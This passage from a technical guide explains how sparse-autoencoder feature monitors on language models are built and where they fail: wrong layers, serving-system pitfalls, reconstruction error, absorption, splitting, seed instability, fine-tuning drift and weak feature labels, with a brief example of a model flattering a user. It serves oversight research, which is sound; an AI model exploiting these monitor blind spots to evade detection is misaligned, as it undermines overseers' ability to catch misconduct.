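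An autoencoder trained on a base model also runs without errors on a fine-tuned version of that model. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained their 256 autoencoders on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the chat version has hidden states of the same size. Fine-tuning may have changed what those states contain, which adds to the problem Goodfire had with features learned from web text. Good results on the base model therefore don't show that the readings are sound on the chat version.

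Input to a chat model should also follow the model's template, which places special markers in a fixed arrangement around each turn of the conversation. Each hidden state depends on all earlier tokens, so changing the markers changes every reading after them. A common mistake is to apply the template, which already includes the start-of-text marker, and then tokenize the result with a function that adds a second one. The reply often still looks normal, but a threshold set with one marker may not suit readings taken with two.

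The first token often has an abnormally large hidden state, as Delisle and Tan found in Llama 3.1 8B. The features active on this token can dominate a display or a maximum taken over the whole prompt, yet they reveal almost nothing about the text. One SAELens example excludes this position when averaging the number of active features.

### Checking a monitor against published values

Two measurements catch many of these mistakes. A developer runs a few thousand tokens of ordinary text through the monitor, leaves out first tokens and counts the active features per token. The second measurement is the share of the hidden states' variance that the autoencoder fails to rebuild:

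$$\text{unexplained share} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here *x̄* is the average hidden state over the test text. Both results should be close to the publisher's.

| Autoencoder | Published active features per token | Published reconstruction quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 (Goodfire's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*) | 91 | |
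| Llama 3.3 70B, layer 50 (Goodfire) | 121 | |
| OLMo 3 7B Think, layer 7 (dams2005) | 64, fixed | 0.27 normalised error |
| OLMo 3 7B Think, layer 31 (dams2005) | 128, fixed | 0.33 normalised error |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 24 (*sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*) | 80 | About 80% of variance explained |

If the Llama 8B monitor finds 600 active features per token instead of about 91, something in the setup is wrong. The count is of little use for a TopK autoencoder, which always has 64 active features, even on the wrong layer. That mistake can be detected only from the reconstruction error.

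The formula has to match the publisher's, because some publishers divide by the squared length of the hidden states without first subtracting the average. Including the first token can also make a bad setup look good. In Llama 3.1 8B, an autoencoder that reconstructed only the dominant direction would then seem to explain almost everything.

Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states because each layer only adds to the running sum, so an off-by-one mistake in the hook's layer may raise the error only modestly. Measuring the error at the intended layer and at the layers on either side can catch this mistake. If a neighbour gives a clearly lower error, the hook is probably in the wrong place.

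These checks also need real text. Before publishing, dams2005 confirmed that the exported weights matched the originals exactly and that 256 real hidden states gave finite reconstructions. This is a sensible test of the files, but it would usually miss a wrong-layer error, because hidden states from the wrong layer usually give finite reconstructions too.

A stricter test is to save the tokens of one conversation, run them through a reference setup such as SAELens with Transformers, and check that the same features have nearly the same activations at the same positions. Lin reports that such comparisons on more than 50 models uncovered wrong outputs in several other interpretability tools, so it is worth checking established software as well as new code.

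### What the calculation costs

The Qwen3-8B autoencoder in the table has 65,536 features for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. Running its full encoder takes 268 million multiply-adds per token, which adds a little over 3% to the roughly 8 billion the model itself needs. Computing only 50 selected features of a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder takes about 205,000 multiply-adds per token, less than 0.003% of the model's total.

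Running full encoders on many layers takes a lot of compute. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and a 65,536-feature encoder on each would need 9.7 billion multiply-adds per token, more than the model itself. Widening a single autoencoder to 262,144 features raises its encoder's compute to about 13% of the model's.

Decoding speed is limited mainly by the time a graphics card takes to fetch weights from memory, not by arithmetic. At 16 bits per number, the full encoder occupies about 537 megabytes, or about 3% of the model's 16 gigabytes. The encoder weights for 50 features occupy 0.4 megabytes.

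Moving and storing the results can take more resources than computing them. Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the hidden states from four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 megabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens. One state from one layer is about 8 kilobytes, whereas 50 feature activations take up 100 bytes. A live monitor can therefore compute its features on the graphics card, send those and discard the state. However, examining the reply later with a different feature then requires running the text through the model again.

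The best available measurement of the total slowdown comes from *vLLM-Lens*, a free vLLM plug-in hosted by the UK AI Security Institute. Its developers generated 1,000 replies with OPT-30B, an older open model from Meta, and captured one layer's hidden state for every token. This took about 20% longer than plain vLLM. The test didn't include an autoencoder, so the extra time came from collecting, moving and returning the states. Sending only a few activations might be faster, but the developers didn't test that.

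The same test ran about 8 times faster than in Hugging Face Transformers and about 45 times faster than in TransformerLens. The developers caution that they had tuned their plug-in on the machines they used for the comparison, but most of the difference comes from vLLM, which is much faster than Transformers even without a monitor. Giving up vLLM to use an ordinary hook may slow generation far more than running the autoencoder does.

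### What a serving system changes

The pseudocode is written for a program that controls its own loop and processes one conversation at a time. Servers such as vLLM and SGLang process many users' requests together, and Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* explains why a simple hook fails there. Goodfire modified SGLang to collect hidden states from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model.

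The server constantly regroups requests to keep the graphics cards busy, a technique called continuous batching. Tokens from unrelated conversations then reach the hook as one long list, with no separate dimension to distinguish the conversations. The hook must use the server's records to determine which request each row belongs to. *vLLM-Lens* uses two of vLLM's internal lists, one with the position where each request starts and the other with the request's identifier. If a monitor matches rows to the wrong request, it can raise an alarm about the wrong user. Leaving out row 0 also no longer removes every outlier first token, because each conversation has its own.

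Servers also split long prompts into chunks and process them in separate passes. A hook that treats its first call as the whole prompt will label the remaining chunks as generated text. With prefix caching, the server can reuse stored results for the text that two prompts share at the start, and an ordinary hook never receives those positions.

Large models also use tensor parallelism, in which several graphics cards each compute part of every layer. Partway through a layer, each card holds only a partial result, but after the cards sum their results, they all hold the same complete residual stream. Goodfire captured the states after this sum, and *vLLM-Lens* reads them from only one card, since reading from all the cards in an eight-card setup would give eight identical copies.

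CUDA graphs are the largest obstacle for live monitoring. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of graphics-card operations that the server replays at each decode step, which saves the time needed to launch each operation separately. Replaying it doesn't run the model's Python code, so ordinary hooks aren't called. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) avoids this by turning CUDA graphs off with `enforce_eager=True`. Goodfire also ran without CUDA graphs, but it was only processing finished texts, where they matter much less than in decoding.

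The plug-in by Ko and colleagues is better for live use. It makes capturing the hidden states part of the recording, so each replay copies the chosen states into fixed areas of memory, and the plug-in collects them after the pass. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown in decoding as small but give no figure.

Messenger's example works for its original purpose but can fail as a monitor. It runs one prompt, generates one token and saves the last row of the hidden states to a file. With several users, that row belongs to whichever request is last in the list, and if a reply is longer than one token, each pass overwrites the file from the previous one. In vLLM's code for Llama models, a layer also returns its latest addition separately from the running sum, and the residual stream is the two added together. The example saves only the latest addition, which is the wrong input for a residual-stream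 autoencoder.

Some servers also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. The hook then receives hidden states for draft tokens that the large model rejects. The monitor has to discard those readings, or it will report features for tokens that never appeared in the output.

Copying data off the graphics card can also slow generation. If the hook waits for each copy to finish, the card sits idle. Goodfire first copies the states to spare memory on the same card, then a separate thread moves them to the computer's main memory while the model continues. This design processed 14,000 tokens per second on eight graphics cards, but that figure is for prefill only, so a monitored reply may be generated at a different speed. Background copying also means that a reading may arrive after the server has sent the next token.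 A monitor that has to block text must wait for the reading, although waiting for 50 numbers takes much less time than waiting for full hidden states.

### Existing tools

miLLM's *Probe Monitoring* describes the closest thing to a ready-made live monitor. miLLM runs a model behind the same kind of interface as OpenAI's and encodes the hidden state during each pass. It sends the 5 to 100 most active features to a web page, which shows them in a bar chart and keeps a history with request identifiers and token positions. It also lists how often each feature was among the most active, with its average, minimum and maximum activation.

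These statistics appear to cover only the tokens on which a feature was listed. If so, a feature listed on only one token in a thousand, with an activation of 12, would have an average of 12, and the average would be a poor guide to its usual level. Like any ranking by activation, the list can also omit active features, so an alarm should read its feature's activation directly.

For research on a single machine, SAELens works with TransformerLens, ordinary hooks in Transformers, and NNsight, a library that lets users save a model's internal values by naming them inside a block of code. SAELens autoencoders are PyTorch components, so they accept hidden states from any source. 09Catho's browser display and amaljithkuttamath's page are small examples of this kind of project using GPT-2.

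The tools for vLLM capture hidden states efficiently, but most of them deliver the results too late for a live alarm:

| Tool | What it returns | When the results arrive |
|---|---|---|
| miLLM | Most active features | During generation |
| SAELens with a hook | Any chosen features | Whenever the developer's code sends them |
| vLLM's built-in option | Hidden states from chosen layers | In one file per request |
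| *vLLM-Lens* | Residual-stream states | After the reply is complete |
| vLLM Hook (Ko and colleagues) | Hidden states or a score computed from them | With the generated output |

vLLM's built-in option is mainly for training the small drafting models used in speculative decoding. It saves only the prompt's hidden states unless the user asks for the generated tokens too, and it requires chunked prefill to be off. DMI's *Beyond Hidden States* presents a competing tool that covers both phases and many more kinds of internal value, about 13 times as much data per token. A monitor that needs one layer of the residual stream has no use for most of that.

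Lin's interp-engine is also based on vLLM. In his demonstration, it finished a different kind of internal analysis on DeepSeek V4 Flash about 7 times faster than Transformers, with the same outputs. Measuring how much monitoring slows generation would instead require a comparison with unmonitored vLLM.

A developer who doesn't need to intervene can avoid the serving problem by replaying finished text. *Quote*, an inference engine that lets users replace tokens while a model writes, does this. After the reply ends, it runs the finished token sequence through a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B in Transformers and encodes the hidden states from layer 16. Its developers acknowledge that these states may differ from those that produced the text, and Schmitt-Ulms cites small mismatches between Transformers and vLLM as a source of bugs. The differences are probably minor for a strongly active feature,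 but they could determine whether a feature near a JumpReLU threshold or TopK cutoff is active.

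## What a feature's activation misses

A monitor can read the right layer of the right model with the full encoder and still show zero for a feature when the text contains that feature's concept. Interference and activation thresholds cause some of these misses. The rest depend on which features the autoencoder learned, so better code in the generation loop can't remove them.

### Information outside the dictionary

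An autoencoder has a fixed number of features, and training favours those that improve the reconstruction on many tokens. A concept may get no feature of its own if it is rare, or if a few directions can't capture how the model represents it. Its contribution to the hidden state then ends up in the reconstruction error, which feature activations don't include.

Qian and Scherrer measure the size of this error with a fidelity score:

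$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1. They computed it at the last token of translation prompts, across the layers they studied:

| Autoencoders | Language model | Fidelity | Length of the error, relative to the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 4B | 0.90–0.96 | 4–10% |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.45–0.73 | 27–55% |
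| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26–0.55 | 45–74% |

If a hidden state has length 100, a fidelity of 0.9 leaves an error of length 10, which could contain all of a concept's vector of length 8. On Llama, the fidelity was so low that Qian and Scherrer skipped one of their feature tests. These values come from one token position in an unusual kind of prompt, so they may not hold for ordinary chat. The formula also doesn't subtract the average hidden state, so a large constant component raises the score.

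Even a high fidelity score doesn't guarantee that the features capture a particular signal. The direction that pushed Gemma's translations towards English took effect at layers 15 and 16, where fidelity was at least 0.90. Qian and Scherrer calculated how much of that direction the best combination of the 50 most relevant features' decoder directions could reproduce. The share was 80% at layer 13, but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16. Using 100 features raised the figure for layer 15 only to 54%. When they edited the hidden state with selected features, 0–5% of the outputs were in English, the same as with no edit. Copying in full hidden states from successful prompts raised this to 76–97%.

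He and colleagues also replace the hidden state with its reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text, which tests more directly whether the reconstruction keeps the information the model uses. In their autoencoders for Qwen3-1.7B, raising the target number of active features from 80 to 160 made little difference to the variance explained but generally improved the predictions. The extra features therefore carried information that accounted for little of the hidden state's variance but was still useful to the model. A developer who compares autoencoders only by variance explained would overlook this.

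A larger dictionary helps less than one might expect. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same contexts as smaller ones. A linear function of the hidden state also predicted about half of the error vector. The error is therefore far from random, so it can't be expected to average out over a long reply, and a monitor may fail on the same kind of text every time.

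### Features that miss texts like their own examples

A feature can have a sensible label and still activate on only some of the texts that fit the label. The texts that activate a feature most strongly can't reveal this problem, because the feature activates on all of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for it by generating new texts.

For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, including the 10 that activated it most strongly in a sample of 2 million tokens. They gave these to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for 10 similar new passages. For a feature active on "watermelon", the real passages included one about the price of Densuke watermelons, and the new ones included a sorbet recipe. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They didn't give GPT-4.1-mini a label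 for the feature, so a badly worded label couldn't lower the measured sensitivity.

The main test used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 1 million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and could analyse 2,061. Most scored well, but of the 1,347 with very good interpretability scores, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on at most a fifth. These individual scores are rough because there were only ten passages per feature.

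Poor imitations could have produced the same result, so human raters compared 62 of the failed passages with the feature's real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from real examples, and gave real examples the same rating 83% of the time. This is good evidence that most failures came from the feature rather than from poor imitations, although passages with the relevant word near the start failed somewhat more often.

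Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 for Gemma Scope autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for those with 1 million, so the share of missed passages roughly doubled. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues corrected for how often features are active, and it appeared in all seven autoencoder designs they compared. At a given size, autoencoders with more active features per token had higher sensitivity.

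These averages are probably optimistic for safety monitoring. The study excluded features that activated fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens and those that often became inactive when their examples were cut to about 20 tokens. These rules removed 51% of the features at the smallest size and 79% at the largest. A feature for an unusual kind of misconduct, or one that depends on several paragraphs of context, could easily be among those removed.

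### Absorption

Absorption is a kind of low sensitivity with a known cause. It happens when one concept always implies another. For example, "starts with S" is true of every occurrence of the word "short". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that the pressure to keep few features active then makes the general feature inactive on the specific case.

Let *s* be the direction for "starts with S" and *t* the direction for "short", perpendicular to each other and of length 1. The hidden state for "short" contains *s* + *t*, which an autoencoder can rebuild in two ways:

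$$1 \cdot s + 1 \cdot t \;=\; \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{s+t}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The left side uses two features with a total activation of 2. The right side uses one merged feature with an activation of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the merged one has a lower training penalty, whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their activations.

For the merged version to work, the general feature must be inactive on "short". An encoder direction of *s* − *t* achieves this, since it scores 1 on an ordinary S word and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". So a separate encoder direction can remove interference between features, but it can also create a blind spot.

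Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in an artificial dataset with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of cases, occurred only together with another, present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept did not activate when both were present, so it missed a fifth of the cases containing its concept.

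The same thing happened in Gemma 2 2B. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 3, feature 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S words it detects, was 0.81. It was active on most S words but not on "short", where feature 1085, which represents variants of that word, was active instead. Feature 1085's decoder direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as feature 6510's did, but feature 1085 was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

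Chanin and colleagues then removed each feature's contribution and checked how well the model could name the word's first letter. Removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they deleted the "starts with S" part of that feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S even though the feature for that concept had zero activation.

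They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and at higher rates in wider and sparser autoencoders. They think the true rates are higher than those they measured, because they counted only cases where the general feature was completely inactive and a single other feature clearly dominated. The experiments cover only first letters, so the rate for abstract concepts could be quite different. But absorption requires only a general concept and a more specific one that implies it, so a feature for insecure code might be inactive on database injection attacks if the autoencoder has a separate feature for those.

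Matryoshka autoencoders, a later design, use nested dictionaries that are meant to protect general features. During training, the first few thousand features must reconstruct the hidden state on their own, then a larger set that includes them must do the same, and so on. This penalizes absorption, at least when the specific feature falls outside the smallest set. For example, if that set contains "starts with S" but not "short", leaving the general feature inactive on "short" makes the set's reconstruction worse.

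This doesn't solve the wider problem. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity also fell as dictionary size grew in Matryoshka autoencoders, although their measure combines all causes of missed texts, so it can't isolate absorption. Training on more text doesn't reliably help either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 500 million tokens and found that those trained on less data often had less absorption.

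### Splitting

A larger dictionary can also split one concept among several features that together cover it fully. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder for layer 0, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" (7112) and another for words starting with a capital "L" (7657). A monitor that tracks only 7112 shows zero on "London", even though the autoencoder has made no error.

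They detected splits by training a small classifier on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of the same concept. Adding the second feature clearly raised the score for the letter L but barely changed it for N. Splits were more common in sparser autoencoders.

Splitting is much easier to repair than absorption. A developer can find the parts with the same procedure and set the monitor to respond when any of them is active. Features that absorb a concept are harder to find because their labels usually describe something else. Someone looking for spelling features would not choose one labelled "short", for example. Many words may also each have their own such feature.

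### A different random start

The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, but with different initial weights. They matched features between the two autoencoders and counted two matched features as shared if their encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

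The autoencoders for Pythia 160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of them. Those for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000, shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. The overlap was smaller for wider dictionaries and increased with longer training.

Many features that did not reappear in the other autoencoder still had good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where the feature would activate. Its closest match in the other autoencoder had an average similarity of only 0.10 and concerned characters inside longer, often non-English words. A team that trained the second autoencoder on the same language model might have had no single feature for those citations.

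Most monitors read the residual stream, but Paulo and Belrose's main results come from the feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They found that autoencoders for the residual stream shared fewer features with each other than those for the feed-forward block in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small model, but not in Pythia. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. In Gemma 2 2B, 48–68% were stable and 0.5–4% unstable, depending on the layer and dictionary size. These figures can't be compared directly with Paulo and Belrose's, because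 Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match.

Removing unstable features also damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Explanations of unstable features mostly described word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, whereas stable features more often represented phrases or broader meanings. These results are reassuring for monitoring, but unstable features were also active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%), so a rare concept may have a less stable feature than a common one.

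Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the instability in features between random starts to concepts that crowd into a small region of the space. In an artificial dataset with 32 dimensions, they gave 80 concepts independent directions and placed 20 others within a single plane. Autoencoders from different random starts recovered the 80 almost every time. Features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a few directions can cover a plane equally well in many ways. The plane itself was much more reproducible. If real models behave similarly, a monitor that reads a group of related features will depend less on the random start than one that reads a single feature.

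A feature number such as 6510 has a meaning only within one trained autoencoder. After retraining, the same number refers to an unrelated feature, and the old concept may have a counterpart under another number, several partial counterparts or none. Features can change even when reconstruction remains good. Ghosh and colleagues found that, in one set of autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens instead of 500 million made reconstruction only slightly worse, but only 2% of the features matched closely. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. A developer who replaces the autoencoder has to search for the watched feature again and set a new threshold.

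Comparing several public autoencoders can also make a feature seem more stable than it is. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in the original Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence of stability than agreement between autoencoders trained from different seeds.

### When the language model changes

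Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, creates the opposite situation: the autoencoder stays fixed while the hidden states change. If fine-tuning adds a vector δ to the hidden state for a given text, the score of feature *i* changes by

$$w_i \cdot \delta$$

A small change can turn a feature off. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 6 and a score of 6.5 on some text. If an added vector lowers the score by 0.6, the activation falls from 6.5 to 0. In a TopK autoencoder, a feature can also turn off because fine-tuning raised other features' scores. If the model learns a new concept, or represents an old one in a new direction, the autoencoder may have no feature for it.

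The studies of sensitivity, absorption and random starts above don't estimate how common this is, because each kept its language models unchanged while testing the autoencoders. A feature that is stable across random starts may not survive fine-tuning, because those autoencoders all learned from the same hidden states, and fine-tuning changes the hidden states.

A developer can measure the effect directly by running the same stored texts through the old and new versions of the language model. The texts should include examples of the watched concept as well as ordinary conversations. If the two models wrote their own replies instead, the text would differ, and so would the readings, even if the features worked equally well. The developer should calculate the share of examples on which the feature was active before fine-tuning and is inactive afterwards. They should also compare the reconstruction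 error, since an increase would suggest that the new model's hidden states contain more that the dictionary can't represent. Neither figure covers behaviour that exists only in the new model.

### What an inactive feature shows

How much a zero should reassure anyone depends on the monitor's sensitivity to the concept, *s*, and its false-positive rate, *q*. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{present} \mid \text{inactive})}{P(\text{absent} \mid \text{inactive})} = \frac{P(\text{present})}{P(\text{absent})} \times \frac{1-s}{1-q}$$

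Suppose that 10% of replies contain the concept and the false-positive rate is 1%. With a sensitivity of 0.86, about the average Tian and colleagues found for the largest dictionaries, an inactive feature lowers the probability that a reply contains the concept from 10% to 1.5%. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the probability falls to 5.3%, and with 0.2, only to 8.2%. If the sensitivity has not been measured, we know only that this feature did not activate, in this autoencoder and at this layer.

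The 0.86 also applies only to texts that resemble a feature's own strongest examples, which may cover only part of what the label suggests. If the examples for a feature labelled "insecure code" all show leaked passwords, the feature could score perfectly and still miss every other kind of insecure code. The formula therefore needs a sensitivity measured on labelled examples of everything the monitor should catch, including rare and indirect forms.

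Many zeros in a row are weaker evidence that a concept is absent than they seem, because most of the causes of missed detections described here are systematic. A feature that absorption has made inactive on one kind of case will be inactive each time that case occurs, so 20 zeros may be little better evidence than one. If each of the 20 tokens instead gave an independent 50% chance of detection, the chance of missing the concept on all of them would be about one in a million. Readings from other layers, or from an independently trained autoencoder, could add evidence, but only if they don't miss the same examples.

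## How features get their labels and how a label can be tested

When a watched feature activates, the person who receives the alarm sees little more than the feature's label. The label is usually a language model's guess, with no known correct answer to check it against. According to *DECODE* (2026), which studies how this labeling process fails, researchers typically inspect only about a hundred features by hand, although an autoencoder may have more than 200,000.

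### One label from start to finish

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open-source labelling pipeline, described in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and released many of its labels together with Neuronpedia. The pipeline runs 10 million tokens of web text through the language model and records where each feature is active. For each feature, it then picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, marks the activating tokens, lists their activations and prompts Llama 3.1 70B to describe the pattern briefly.

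The label depends heavily on which snippets the model is given. The model described a buffer in the ordinary sense of something that separates or protects one thing from another when it was given the snippets with the strongest activations. It wrote a clumsier phrase, which also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television series *Buffy*, when the snippets came from the whole range of activations.

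The next step is to score the label by giving it to a language model with five new snippets at a time. The model predicts whether the feature is active on each snippet. Paulo and colleagues call this test detection. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In the comparison of labelling methods, each feature had 100 snippets that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not, so guessing would score 0.5.

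The neat "buffer" label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.80 on fuzzing, while the clumsy one scored 0.93 and 0.95. A monitor using the neat label could therefore have indicated a protective barrier when the conversation was about a vampire series.

Sampling broadly can also produce a worse label. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to a label that scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. A broad sample led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing. Over roughly 500 features, the median label scored about 0.75, compared with 0.51 for labels assigned at random.

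Detection and fuzzing scores sometimes differ. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The scoring model recognised the right verbs when they were marked, but it couldn't predict which texts would activate the feature. The detection score is more relevant for flagging whole replies.

An older method from OpenAI, called simulation, has a model predict the feature's activation on every token, then correlates the predictions with the real activations. It costs far more than detection. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that switching to detection and open models cuts the cost about 150-fold.

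### What a good score can hide

The inactive snippets in these tests are random web text, and very few contain anything close to the concept. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that tests with random snippets can't distinguish a feature for a word in one particular context from a feature for the word in general. "Deception" and "the word *lie*" might therefore score almost equally well as labels for the same feature.

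How good a score is also depends on the mix of sequences in the test. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for comparing autoencoders, gives its judge 14 sequences per feature, of which 10 are random, 2 have the strongest activations, and 2 are drawn with a preference for strong activations. If the feature is inactive on all the random sequences, a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right 71% of the time.

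Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that active and inactive snippets can usually be told apart without the label in the fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 small. The active snippets are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so their ninth token is nearly always marked, while in inactive snippets it almost never is. Chen tested a rule that checks only for this mark. Over 500 features, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive snippets) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

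Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code. When he placed the marks in the inactive snippets at random instead, the rule's accuracy fell to 0.880. Only a few snippets could show whether the language models had used the shortcut, and those showed no sign of it. The stored scores may therefore be sound, but they need a comparison, which is easy to make by scoring each feature with another feature's label. On text without the shortcut, one scoring model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 when it received the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

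In these scores, too, labels fit weak activations less well, as Templeton and colleagues saw in four features. Paulo and colleagues found that as activations weakened, accuracy fell fastest for labels written from the strongest examples. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used no labels and still found the strongest activations easiest to distinguish from other text. Some of the poor fit therefore comes from the features themselves, and better wording can't fix it. The tests also contain few texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature, which is the kind of failure Tian and colleagues measured.

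Average scores for a whole autoencoder can mislead in another way. In a March 2025 progress update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues object that the usual average counts every feature equally, however often it is active. In their extreme example, most features each detect one specific pair of tokens and are easy to label, while the few remaining features do all the reconstruction and have no clear meaning.

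Suppose 15,900 features are each active on one token in 10,000 and have labels that score 0.9, while another 100 are each active on 30% of tokens and have labels that score 0.1. The plain average score is 0.895. An average token activates only 1.6 features from the first group and 30 from the second, so the average weighted by frequency is 0.14. A person watching a live display would mostly see features whose labels are nearly useless.

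The earlier JumpReLU study found that real autoencoders have a much smaller share of such frequent features. Even so, 70 features that are each active on more than 10% of tokens would add at least seven entries to an average token's list. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting the frequency-weighted average alongside the plain one. A developer who watches only a few features should check those features' individual scores, because neither average describes them.

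### Three things a label can mean

A feature labelled "flattery" might be active because the text mentions flattery, as in a summary of Machiavelli's advice to princes, or because the model is about to write a flattering word, for whatever reason. It might also be active because the model is flattering the user, for instance by calling a weak poem a masterpiece. The display would show the same label in all three cases, but only the last would justify an alarm about the model's conduct.

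In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that detect something in the input from features that drive the output. They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most when applied directly to the model's output step. A feature's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strengthened the feature and measured how much this raised the probability of a listed token after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

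A layer-8 feature for "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect on the topic of the text, and strengthening it to an extreme made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Strengthening it by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

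Features in the first half of the model typically had high input scores, and those in the last third typically had high output scores. Few features scored high on both. Features in the middle layers tended to score low on both, so their role remains unclear.

On a live monitor, the position of an activation is a rough clue to what the feature represents, because a feature for a word already in the text can activate on that word, while a feature for a word the model is about to write has to activate on an earlier token. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that activates where the next word is likely to concern reputation. The label based on its activating texts scored only 0.6 on detection, although the feature's effect on the output was easy to describe.

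Neither of Arad and colleagues' scores measures whether a feature tracks what the model is doing. An output feature for "brilliant" could promote that word just as much in an honest review of a brilliant book as in flattery. Checking whether the feature tracks flattery requires keeping the words the same and changing the situation.

### When a label names a meaning but the feature tracks wording

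*Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* ran 70 texts from seven categories through GPT-2 small and looked for features that were strongly active on only one category. The best "math" feature was active mainly on +, =, ^ and /, regardless of the subject, so it also activated on Python code that contained arithmetic. The best "Python" feature was active on the characters "):" and on keywords such as "for" and "if". The post was a learning exercise on a very small model, and LessWrong's automatic filter rejected it under the site's rule against AI-assisted writing. It can't establish how often features that seem to track a subject actually track particular characters or words.

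Smith and colleagues had a similar problem with safety data. Only their harmless prompts included questions, so a feature that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. Someone who labelled it from that contrast alone might have called it a detector of harmless requests.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested systematically for this kind of mistake. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's strongest activating tokens into the ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the features became significantly more active, counting small effects. In the main experiments, 23–66% of the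 features showed a large effect.

In a harder test of 248 of the remaining features, Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature was detecting and wrote counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning, meant to activate the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning, meant to leave it inactive. A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if its activation exceeded half the feature's maximum on the original reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if its activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. None of the features passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

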